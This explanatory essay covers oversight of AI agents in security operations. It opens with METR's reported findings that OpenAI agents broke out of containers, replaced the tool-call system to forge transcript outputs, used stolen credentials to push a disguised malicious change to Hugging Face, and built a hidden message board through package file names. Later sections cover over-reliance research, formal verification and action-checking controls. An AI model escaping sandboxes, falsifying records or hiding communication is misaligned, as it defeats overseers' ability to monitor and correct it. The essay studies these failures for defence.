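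Some agents had also tampered with the evidence. They broke out of their containers, the closed environments in which they ran, and replaced part of the system that carried out tool calls, which let an agent appear to issue one command while running another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear signs of such forgery in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the examples were small and obvious, and setting up the forgery left visible traces. However, METR's search missed some forgeries that METR knew about, and METR cannot rule out subtler ones.

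OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool calls, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's statement that the agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts, unless the two reports describe different logs or attempts. A security centre should therefore keep the firewall's own log on a system that the agent cannot reach.

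The agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI has tried to avoid training models on their chains of thought. If so, the reasoning was candid partly because the agents had never learned that what they wrote there had consequences, and a company that began penalizing models for the content of their reasoning might lose that candor.

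Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, and nobody could have read them all in six days, so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies by the model but is not confident that it would have detected them. METR's counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than its impressions of the agents' attitudes.

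The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI restricted it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date but says that virtually all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. That could take weeks or months.

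An Australian case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, took longer to discover. The access happened in June but became known only in August, and it was reported in September. At least 32 days therefore passed before discovery, in which time the firewall agent would take 320,000 actions. A complete record would still help investigators afterwards, but the damage can be limited only if somebody reads the record promptly or a check blocks the action.

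### What operators ask for and what vendors disclose

Elsayed and Jones also report a survey of 370 executives who help make decisions about AI governance. 76.1 per cent rated "transparent audit trails tracing agent logic and sources" as critical or highly critical for trusting agents' decisions, and 80.2 per cent said the same of automated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. 40 per cent rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical.

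The wording about audit trails combines an agent's sources with its logic. A centre can record the sources almost perfectly by saving what the agent reads, but its only record of the logic is the model's stated reasoning. The respondents may care more about records than most managers do, since governance is part of their work. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and stands to gain if companies want better records.

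The interviewees asked for several records that do not depend on a model's honesty. They wanted a list of every agent in the company and its owner, and a map of which other agents and tools each one can reach. They also wanted each decision stored with the permissions in force at the time and how the agent had proved its identity. With these records, the person investigating the open port could immediately see that the agent had permission to expose the payroll server, and ask who had granted it.

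Vendors publish much less about their products than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 widely used agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system card. A buyer cannot learn from the underlying model's card which tools the finished agent can use or what it records.

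Vendors also have commercial reasons to withhold reasoning text. OpenAI gave METR's researchers raw chains of thought but, citing intellectual property, let them publish only thirty extracts, so the researchers had to paraphrase others. A centre that expects to investigate its own agent should therefore find out before signing a contract whether it will receive the full chain of thought or only a summary, and how long the vendor will keep the model version needed for a replay.

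## Whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly

A complete trace helps an investigator afterwards, but it comes too late for the operator on duty. The security centre could also make the firewall agent ask her before it opens a port or blocks an address, and give its reasons with each request. Designers who add explanations usually expect people to follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people, and in several experiments explanations made people agree with the system more often even when it was wrong.

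### Appropriate reliance

A person relies on a system appropriately if she follows its good recommendations and overrides its bad ones. She can go wrong by following a bad recommendation or overriding a good one.

| | Operator follows | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Agent is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

Over-reliance on machines is also known as automation bias, and the habit of rejecting a machine's good advice as algorithm aversion.

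Suppose the agent makes 100 recommendations, each to block an address or leave it alone, and 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Because there are only two options, the operator makes the right decision whenever she overrides a wrong recommendation. The figures below are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right recommendation | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Follows a wrong recommendation | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
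| Total agreement with the agent | 78 | 91 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 14 = 86 | 76 + 5 = 81 |

The explanations raise agreement by 13 points and lower joint accuracy by five. The agent alone would be right 80 times. Together, the operator and the agent do clearly better than that without explanations, but barely better with them.

In general, let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right. If explanations raise the operator's rate of following by *r* when the agent is right and by *w* when it is wrong, joint accuracy changes by

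*a* × *r* − (1 − *a*) × *w*.

In this example, the change in accuracy is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.45 = −0.05, a loss of 5 points. If the agent were right 95 per cent of the time, the same explanations would improve accuracy by 2.5 points, and a centre that measured only overall accuracy would count them as a success. But the operator would still accept 75 per cent of wrong recommendations instead of 30 per cent, so an attacker who could trick the agent would get past her two and a half times as often.

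Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. Two loan applications may be identical, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults, so the same advice would deserve trust in only one of the cases. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. This standard is sensible for loans, but an operator can learn little from the firewall agent's record on ordinary reports about how it will handle a forged one, so the operator also needs some way to tell which recommendations an attacker may have influenced.

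### Readable models and an apartment with three bathrooms

Rudin wants people to use models they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether reading a model helps ordinary people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw how much each fact added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. Since the predictions were practically identical in every version, differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

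In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of an eight-fact model whose workings were hidden, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's figure.

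The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see that figure corrected the estimate less than people who saw a model whose workings were hidden. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

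The likely reason is that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. A security centre could easily copy both measures by flagging requests that differ from the usual pattern and asking the operator for her own judgement before showing her the agent's.

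These results do not refute Rudin. The participants were members of the public who had seen a few practice apartments, whereas she is mainly concerned with experts who can study a model before anyone relies on it. Like these experts, the students in the wolf-and-husky experiment had to judge a classifier as a whole, which is a different task from judging a single recommendation, and explanations seemed to help them.

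### Explanations that persuade

Earlier studies seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy on their own and 74.6 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone reached 87.0 per cent, so they would have done better to leave the decision to it. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their results, including blind faith.

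Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential phrases in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

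On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. When people saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's choice, they were right 88 per cent of the time. The difference the explanation made was not statistically significant, and the other two tasks showed no significant gain from explanations either.

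This lack of change hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

Two attempts to improve the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. In one, a researcher instead of the AI chose which phrases to highlight in the reviews. In the other, the AI gave reasons for both possible answers whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, but doubting a recommendation is only useful if the person can work out the right answer herself.

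### Explanations that people can check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that people skip checking an AI's answer when checking takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

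In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong answers. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, and people also chose the right exit more often. A written route ("left, up, right") did not help, since following it was nearly as tedious as solving the maze. In a small further test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

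People also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, which an employer can influence, rather than a fixed human weakness.

Fok and Weld propose more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the recommendation. Finding a way through a large maze may require a long search, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. Highlighted phrases in a film review don't let a reader check the AI's classification in this way. In their example, an AI classifies a review as positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the AI, but a reader who trusts it will wrongly conclude that the review is positive.

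One review sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

| | Better together | Not better together |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed checking | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow checking | 3 | 21 |

In the three exceptions, which include two results from Bansal and colleagues, people also did better when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, after the results were published. A stronger test would have independent judges rate the explanations before the experiment.

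On this account, a faithful explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good decision in a single case. Suppose an agent asks to block an address because of an outside report, but its explanation instead cites three firewall log entries that show payroll files going there. The explanation is unfaithful, but the operator can still open the log, see the transfers and approve the block with good reason. The same explanation would mislead an investigator who wanted to know what had influenced the agent. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) want explanations to provide testable evidence of why an agent acted. This would help both the operator and the investigator, but it is harder to achieve.

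Checkable explanations could also save a lot of work. If an operator could check each of the agent's 10,000 daily actions in ten seconds instead of two minutes, the centre would need about four people on eight-hour shifts instead of 42.

Explanations are harder to check when an adversary is involved. In the maze studies, the researchers ensured that every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route, whereas an attacker who forges a report will try to make the agent's reasons look sound. Fok and Weld's example of a checkable explanation is a highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm, provided that it comes from a trusted source. If the firewall agent quotes the planted report about an urgent security scan, the operator can confirm that the quotation is accurate, but the quotation doesn't show whether anyone authorised the scan. She needs evidence the attacker could not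 have written, such as the centre's own list of scheduled scans.

Some recommendations can't be checked when they are made. Nobody can confirm from a prisoner's file that he will commit another crime, or from today's network traffic that a quiet address will become malicious next week. Fok and Weld expect explanations to add little in those cases.

### Automation bias in military decisions

In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because the organisation's established practice favoured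 the automatic settings. The operators were therefore only part of the problem, and a better explanation on the screen might have achieved little if their organisation had taught them to accept the machine's recommendations.

Trusting a machine too little can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. If a navy responded to the Patriot accidents by teaching its crews to distrust machines, it could make this kind of disaster more likely.

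In a simplified task, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance that they changed it after AI advice was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in it and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

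These figures do not show how often people relied on the AI appropriately, because changing a wrong answer after good advice counts the same as changing a right one after bad advice. Many participants found the task hard. In practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged about 53 per cent correct, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to want help.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often, and the researchers conclude that they were less prone to automation bias, possibly because of their training. But the cadets also recognised the aircraft correctly in 77 per cent of practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, and people who can do a task themselves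 need advice less. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, and had probably had more experience of AI by then.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. For the civilians, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be one if the description were true, but the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of what they told participants about testing. The cadets were trusting a claim about testing that they could not check. Officers in the field usually have to do the same, so the quality of the tests limits how good their judgement can be.

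A better system may also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more over-reliance errors when automated assistance was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 5,000 sound requests in a row will probably examine the next one less closely, and an attacker can wait until then to send a harmful request.

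### Felt trust and correct decisions

Asking people whether an explanation increased their trust is much easier than measuring whether it improved their decisions, and the results can differ. In the first apartment experiment, participants rated their confidence in the simple model whose workings they could see a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than their confidence in the complex black box, but they did not follow the simple model any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

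Bansal and colleagues found a similar mismatch on the logic questions. When the AI showed only its confidence, 45 per cent of participants rated its assistance as helpful. When it also gave expert-written reasons, and argued for a second answer in doubtful cases, 63 per cent did. Accuracy was practically the same in both conditions. A vendor who surveyed these users could truthfully advertise that they found the product more helpful with explanations, even though the explanations would not help the buyer make more correct decisions.

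Experts may use explanations differently. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. For each plane, the display highlighted the other aircraft that the agent treated as limiting where that plane could safely go. One agent, Hawk, followed rules and decided only the next instruction. The other, Falcon, planned for many aircraft together and drew its plans on the screen.

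The controllers used the display to find fault. They saw that Hawk treated one plane as relevant because a faster aircraft was catching up with another, but they considered the 12-knot difference in speed "basically nothing". They could not understand why Hawk kept directing another plane that should have gone back to navigating for itself. Falcon's complete plans gave them more information, but one controller called it "a lot to interpret".

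These explanations were useful because the controllers could compare them with the traffic on the screen and with what a competent colleague would do. Seeing how an agent worked sometimes made them trust it less, especially when it repeated a mistake. They could also distrust a transparent and safe agent if it did not meet their professional standards.

The findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part, and they did not measure whether the display led to better decisions. A controller's objection to an agent's plan may mean that the plan is bad, or only that it is unfamiliar. The researchers could ask controllers to accept or reject a set of plans, some with planted errors, both with and without the display, to find out which.

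A security centre could run the same kind of test on its own operators. It could slip harmless but wrong requests into the agent's queue, including some based on forged reports, and show the agent's explanations on only half the shifts. If the operators approved 30 per cent of the wrong requests without explanations and 75 per cent with them, the centre should remove the explanations, even if the operators liked them.

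## What can be verified, and with how much understanding

Verification can cover every request an agent might make, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas an operator who reads the agent's explanations judges one request at a time. Verification also does not always require knowing why the agent makes a request.

### The gap between an explanation and a proof

Let *f* be a system and *f*(*x*) its output for the input *x*. An explanation names the causes of an output that somebody has observed: on input *x*₀, the system produced *f*(*x*₀) because of *C*. A verification establishes a statement of a different form:

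for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) has property *P*,

where *X* is a stated set of inputs and *P* is the specification.

Being able to explain what an AI system did doesn't imply being able to verify what it will do, or the reverse. Suppose investigators replay a night's events and find that a firewall agent opened port 8443 because of a planted report. Their explanation is accurate, but it doesn't establish what the agent will do with tomorrow's reports. If the agent's only input were a form that could be filled in 10,000 ways, engineers could test every one and confirm that the agent never opens a port, but they still couldn't say why it blocks any particular address.

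In principle, a complete account of the mechanism would close the gap, because a model's parameters determine its output on every input. But deriving a statement about every input from the parameters requires a proof, which may be far too long to carry out.

A partial explanation of a network can fail on inputs very close to those it was derived from. Researchers often explain a behaviour by naming a "circuit", a subset of the network's components that supposedly produces it. To test the circuit, they fix the other components at constant values and compare its outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) report in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that minute changes to the inputs could stop such circuits from matching the image models they were meant to explain. Their method uses a verifier to prove that the circuit's output differs from the network's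 by at most a set amount for every input in a region.

A circuit proven to agree with a network may not be the only one that does. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, a network of six components computes *x*₂, but one component also computes it alone, as does a separate pair. Proof of agreement therefore doesn't establish which circuit is the cause of the network's output.

### A network small enough to check by hand

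Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Each of the units *h*₁ and *h*₂ outputs its sum, or zero if the sum is negative. These units, called ReLUs, are common in real networks. Suppose the specification requires that *y* never exceed 1.5.

The quickest method is to bound each unit separately. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 and *x*₁ − *x*₂ are at most 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ are too. This proves that *y* ≤ 2 but doesn't settle whether *y* can exceed 1.5.

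A more careful method splits the problem into cases, according to whether each unit is zero or positive.

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | *y* is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Positive | Zero | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Zero | Positive | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| Positive | Positive | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |

The true maximum is 1, which the network reaches whenever *x*₁ = 1, so it meets the specification.

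Somebody who notices how the units interact can skip the cases. *h*₁ reaches 1 only if *x*₂ is 1, and *h*₂ reaches 1 only if *x*₂ is 0, so they cannot both be at their maximum. That rules out *y* = 2, and a sharper version gives the exact answer. Because *x*₁ is at most 1, *h*₁ ≤ *x*₂ and *h*₂ ≤ 1 − *x*₂. Adding these gives

*y* ≤ *x*₂ + (1 − *x*₂) = 1.

Without using this insight, a computer could cut the range of *x*₂ into *n* equal slices and bound the units separately within each. This gives the bound *y* ≤ 1 + 1/*n*. Two slices are enough to prove *y* ≤ 1.5, but proving *y* ≤ 1.01 takes 100, and no number of slices proves *y* ≤ 1.

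### Why cases multiply, and what verifiers can handle

A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2^*n* combinations of zero and positive units. Each ACAS Xu network, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 ReLUs and so up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Verifiers avoid checking most of these because many units stay zero, or stay positive, over the whole set of inputs being checked. They also compute bounds and split the problem into smaller cases only where the bounds are too loose.

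However, no known shortcut works on every network. Researchers can turn a logic puzzle with up to 100 true-or-false variables into a network with one layer of ReLUs, in which a certain output is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would also solve the puzzles quickly, and computer scientists know of no method that always does.

The main comparison of verifiers is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a tool must either prove that the network meets the specification or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The main track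 had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The success rate of 94 per cent depends on which problems people submit and which of those participants vote to include, and the networks are small by current standards. The rate therefore does not show that the field has nearly finished its work.

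| Network | Parameters | What a tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable over stated ranges of five measurements |
| Power grid predictions | 4,000 to 680,000 | The predictions break the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the right class |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to an image don't change the answer |
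| Large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 of the input values don't change the answer |

Transformers are the type of network behind large language models, which have billions of parameters. The designers of the vision transformer problems made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The image classifier with 138 million parameters is much larger, but it accounts for only 18 problems. None of the problems that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a proof about a large language model, though the team behind NeuralSAT, one of the tools, has begun work on GPT models.

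Even a correct proof covers only the set *X* that somebody chose, and attackers can go outside it. A proof that no slight change to the pixels fools a classifier doesn't protect against a sticker on a road sign. The sentence classifiers are most like the firewall agent's situation. A language model turns each sentence, and many rewordings of it, into lists of 30 numbers. The researchers draw the smallest box that contains all the lists, and the verifier tries to prove that a small classifier handles every point in the box correctly. An attacker's rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

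Verifiers also make mistakes. The winner gave one answer that counted as incorrect, and NeuralSAT gave 94. Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and a false one may go unnoticed if no other tool finds the counterexample. The organisers therefore include problems with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find, and they want every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check.

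Such proofs would be particularly useful for Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems solved. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It had no incorrect answers on record, but a checkable proof would let people rely on each result without trusting code that an AI system wrote.

### Shorter proofs from knowledge of the mechanism

In the small network, understanding how the units interact replaced four cases with one line. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried the same idea on transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 tiny models to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to run them all and compare this exhaustive check with shorter proofs.

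The researchers found that each model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The researchers used this to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure.

| Proof | Knowledge it uses | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | None | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
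| Medium | The model has three separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Short | Also, attention rises with the size of a number, whatever the last number is | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

The medium proof is shorter because it doesn't require running the model on every sequence. If one of these models is right on certain sequences that contain at most three different numbers, it is mathematically guaranteed to be right on related sequences too. The short proof groups small numbers together and assumes the worst case for each group.

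Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate account of how the model works guaranteed higher accuracy for the model. Such proofs can therefore test explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses using them to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is.

A guarantee of 95.31 per cent accuracy leaves about 787,000 sequences on which the model might be wrong, and an attacker needs to find only one that it gets wrong. Security requires a proof that covers every input, or at least a list of the inputs the proof covers, so that the system can refuse the rest.

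The main obstacle to longer and more realistic proofs is the part of a model that nobody has explained. This part looks like random noise, and a proof has to assume that the noise combines in the worst possible way, much as the first method for the small network assumed that both units were at their maximum. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a model separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

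Another obstacle was that people had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder that finds a single list of features for many layers at once. The proof tracks the largest possible error layer by layer:

*ε*ₗ = *K*ₗ × *ε*ₗ₋₁ + *t*ₗ

Here *ε*ₗ is the error bound at layer *l*, *K*ₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and *t*ₗ is the new error that the layer adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers is about 10.2, about a thousand times what any one layer adds. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method produced meaningful bounds for some individual layers but not for the whole model.

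So far, knowing how a model works internally has shortened proofs about toy models, but nobody has used such knowledge to prove anything useful about a whole language model.

### Checks that leave the model unexplained

Engineers can avoid proving anything about the model if they put a check between it and the world. Let *f* be the firewall agent and define a new system *g*:

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *f*(*x*) passes the check, and "do nothing" otherwise.

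If the check is correct and doing nothing is acceptable, then *g* has the property for every input, however strangely *f* works inside. This is how the separate tool protects the payroll server's connection to the bank. But such a check can only stop bad actions. An agent that never proposes anything useful also passes, and no filter can enforce "block every intruder within a minute", because doing nothing would break that requirement.

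People can apply checks at four points, each with its own assumptions.

| What people check | What a successful check guarantees | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|
| The output, such as a proof or program | This output meets its formal specification | The specification is right, and so are the checker and the compiler |
| Each proposed action | The action agrees with the rules and trusted records | The records are true, and no action can bypass the check |
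| The surrounding software | The model cannot exceed certain limits, whatever it outputs | The real system matches the one in the proof, and the hardware works |
| Which model is running | The model is the same version that somebody tested | The chip is sound, and the earlier tests were good enough |

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of a checkable output. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program checks every step, so the check is equally reliable whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. People still have to read the theorem's statement, because the model may have proved something easier than what they wanted.

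A model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. But if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Even then, the proof is usually about the source code, and a compiler like Ken Thompson's could add a back door when it compiles the program.

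### Checking a firewall change against trusted records

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to check an agent's individual actions. For each action, the agent must fill in a structured form stating the purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the level of risk and any untrusted material it has read. A server compares these claims with facts it holds independently, such as what the user asked for and what the policy permits. The paper does not treat the agent's free-form reasons as permission to act or as a reliable account of why it acted.

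The server then allows the action, sends it to a person for review, or denies it. If ordinary access controls produce a different result, the stricter one applies, so a persuasive form can never give the agent more authority than it already had.

For numerical limits, the rule is

amount in the command ≤ amount the agent claims ≤ amount the request allows.

Suppose an operator asks the firewall agent to block up to 20 addresses. If the agent claims that it will block five and its command lists five, the command passes this check. If the command lists 12, the server denies it because the agent claimed only five. If the agent claims 30, the server denies that too, because it exceeds the operator's limit of 20.

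Ordinary access controls did not stop the agent from opening port 8443 after it read the planted report. But if the operator had asked the agent only to block hostile addresses, the server would deny opening a port because that would contradict the request. The server would also deny a form that did not mention the outside report, since the server keeps its own record of what the agent has read. Neither check would require anyone to know why the agent believed the report.

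The method is much weaker against a forged report that calls a legitimate supplier's address hostile. The agent correctly states that it plans to block one address and has read an outside report. Both statements match the server's records, so the block may go ahead unless the centre has a trusted list of its suppliers' addresses. The check detects contradictions with the records, so it cannot detect a false belief about something the records don't cover.

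Zhu and Wang tested their system on 136 scenarios, and it gave the specified result in all of them. Since they wrote both the scenarios and the rules, this mainly shows that the program follows the rules. In an exploratory exercise with real language models, there was agreement in only 156 of 224 attempts. In a further test based on a public collection of attacks, existing controls already prevented all 12 attacks from going ahead automatically, and the new check denied them outright. Zhu and Wang have not tested what happens after a person approves an action that the server sent for review.

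The guarantee depends on the server's records and the software that enforces its decisions, so it does not apply if an attacker corrupts the records or bypasses the server. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in July 2026, when they tampered with the system that carried out their tool calls.

### The software around the model, and which model it is

That incident is a reason to verify the surrounding software as well. For example, engineers might prove that data can leave the agent's computer only through one monitored connection. A short program is easier to inspect and to prove things about than a language model.

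But the proof covers only the routes in the engineers' description of the system. OpenAI's agents built a message board in their shared store of software packages. A proof that they could reach nothing except that store might have been correct without ruling this out. To rule it out, somebody would have had to anticipate that agents could communicate through file names and forbid it in the specification.

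Attestation is a more limited check of whether the supplier is running the model that the security centre tested. When a computer loads the model, a protected chip calculates a short number, called a fingerprint, from the model's file. The fingerprint will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one parameter. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key from its manufacturer. The centre checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it tested.

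The centre could then detect an updated model almost at once instead of hours later. But attestation does not show that the tested model was safe, because a model with a planted response to an odd phrase still has a valid fingerprint. The fingerprint must also cover the agent's instructions and tools, since changing those can alter its behaviour as much as changing the model.

Security specialists value these methods. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and other organisations what would most improve AI security. Protecting models with this kind of hardware came fourth in importance, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. The paper discloses that one co-author helped found a company that could gain from the recommendation on formal verification.

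### Who writes the specification?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of verification, to provide guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that people can check. If this worked for powerful systems, people could rely on them without understanding their internals.

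The third component is a hard technical problem, but even if somebody solves it, critics can still object to the first two. A proof about the world model applies to the real world only if the model is accurate in the ways that matter. For the payroll connection, the world model is a map of the network and a list of the bank's addresses, which engineers can check and correct. For an agent that sends emails to people, the model would have to predict how they react. An attacker also looks for the parts of the world that the model gets wrong.

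One defence is to make the world model cautious enough to include everything that might happen. This gives valid proofs, but they may be useless in the same way as the proof that *y* ≤ 2. If the model treats every unknown address as possibly vital to a hospital, the verifier will never let the firewall agent block anything.

The specification raises a different difficulty. A security centre would like to prove that its agent is harmless, but "harmless" can be defined precisely in several ways.

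- The agent never leaves anybody worse off than if it had done nothing. Almost every useful block fails this test, since it inconveniences at least the intruder, and often other customers who share the intruder's address.
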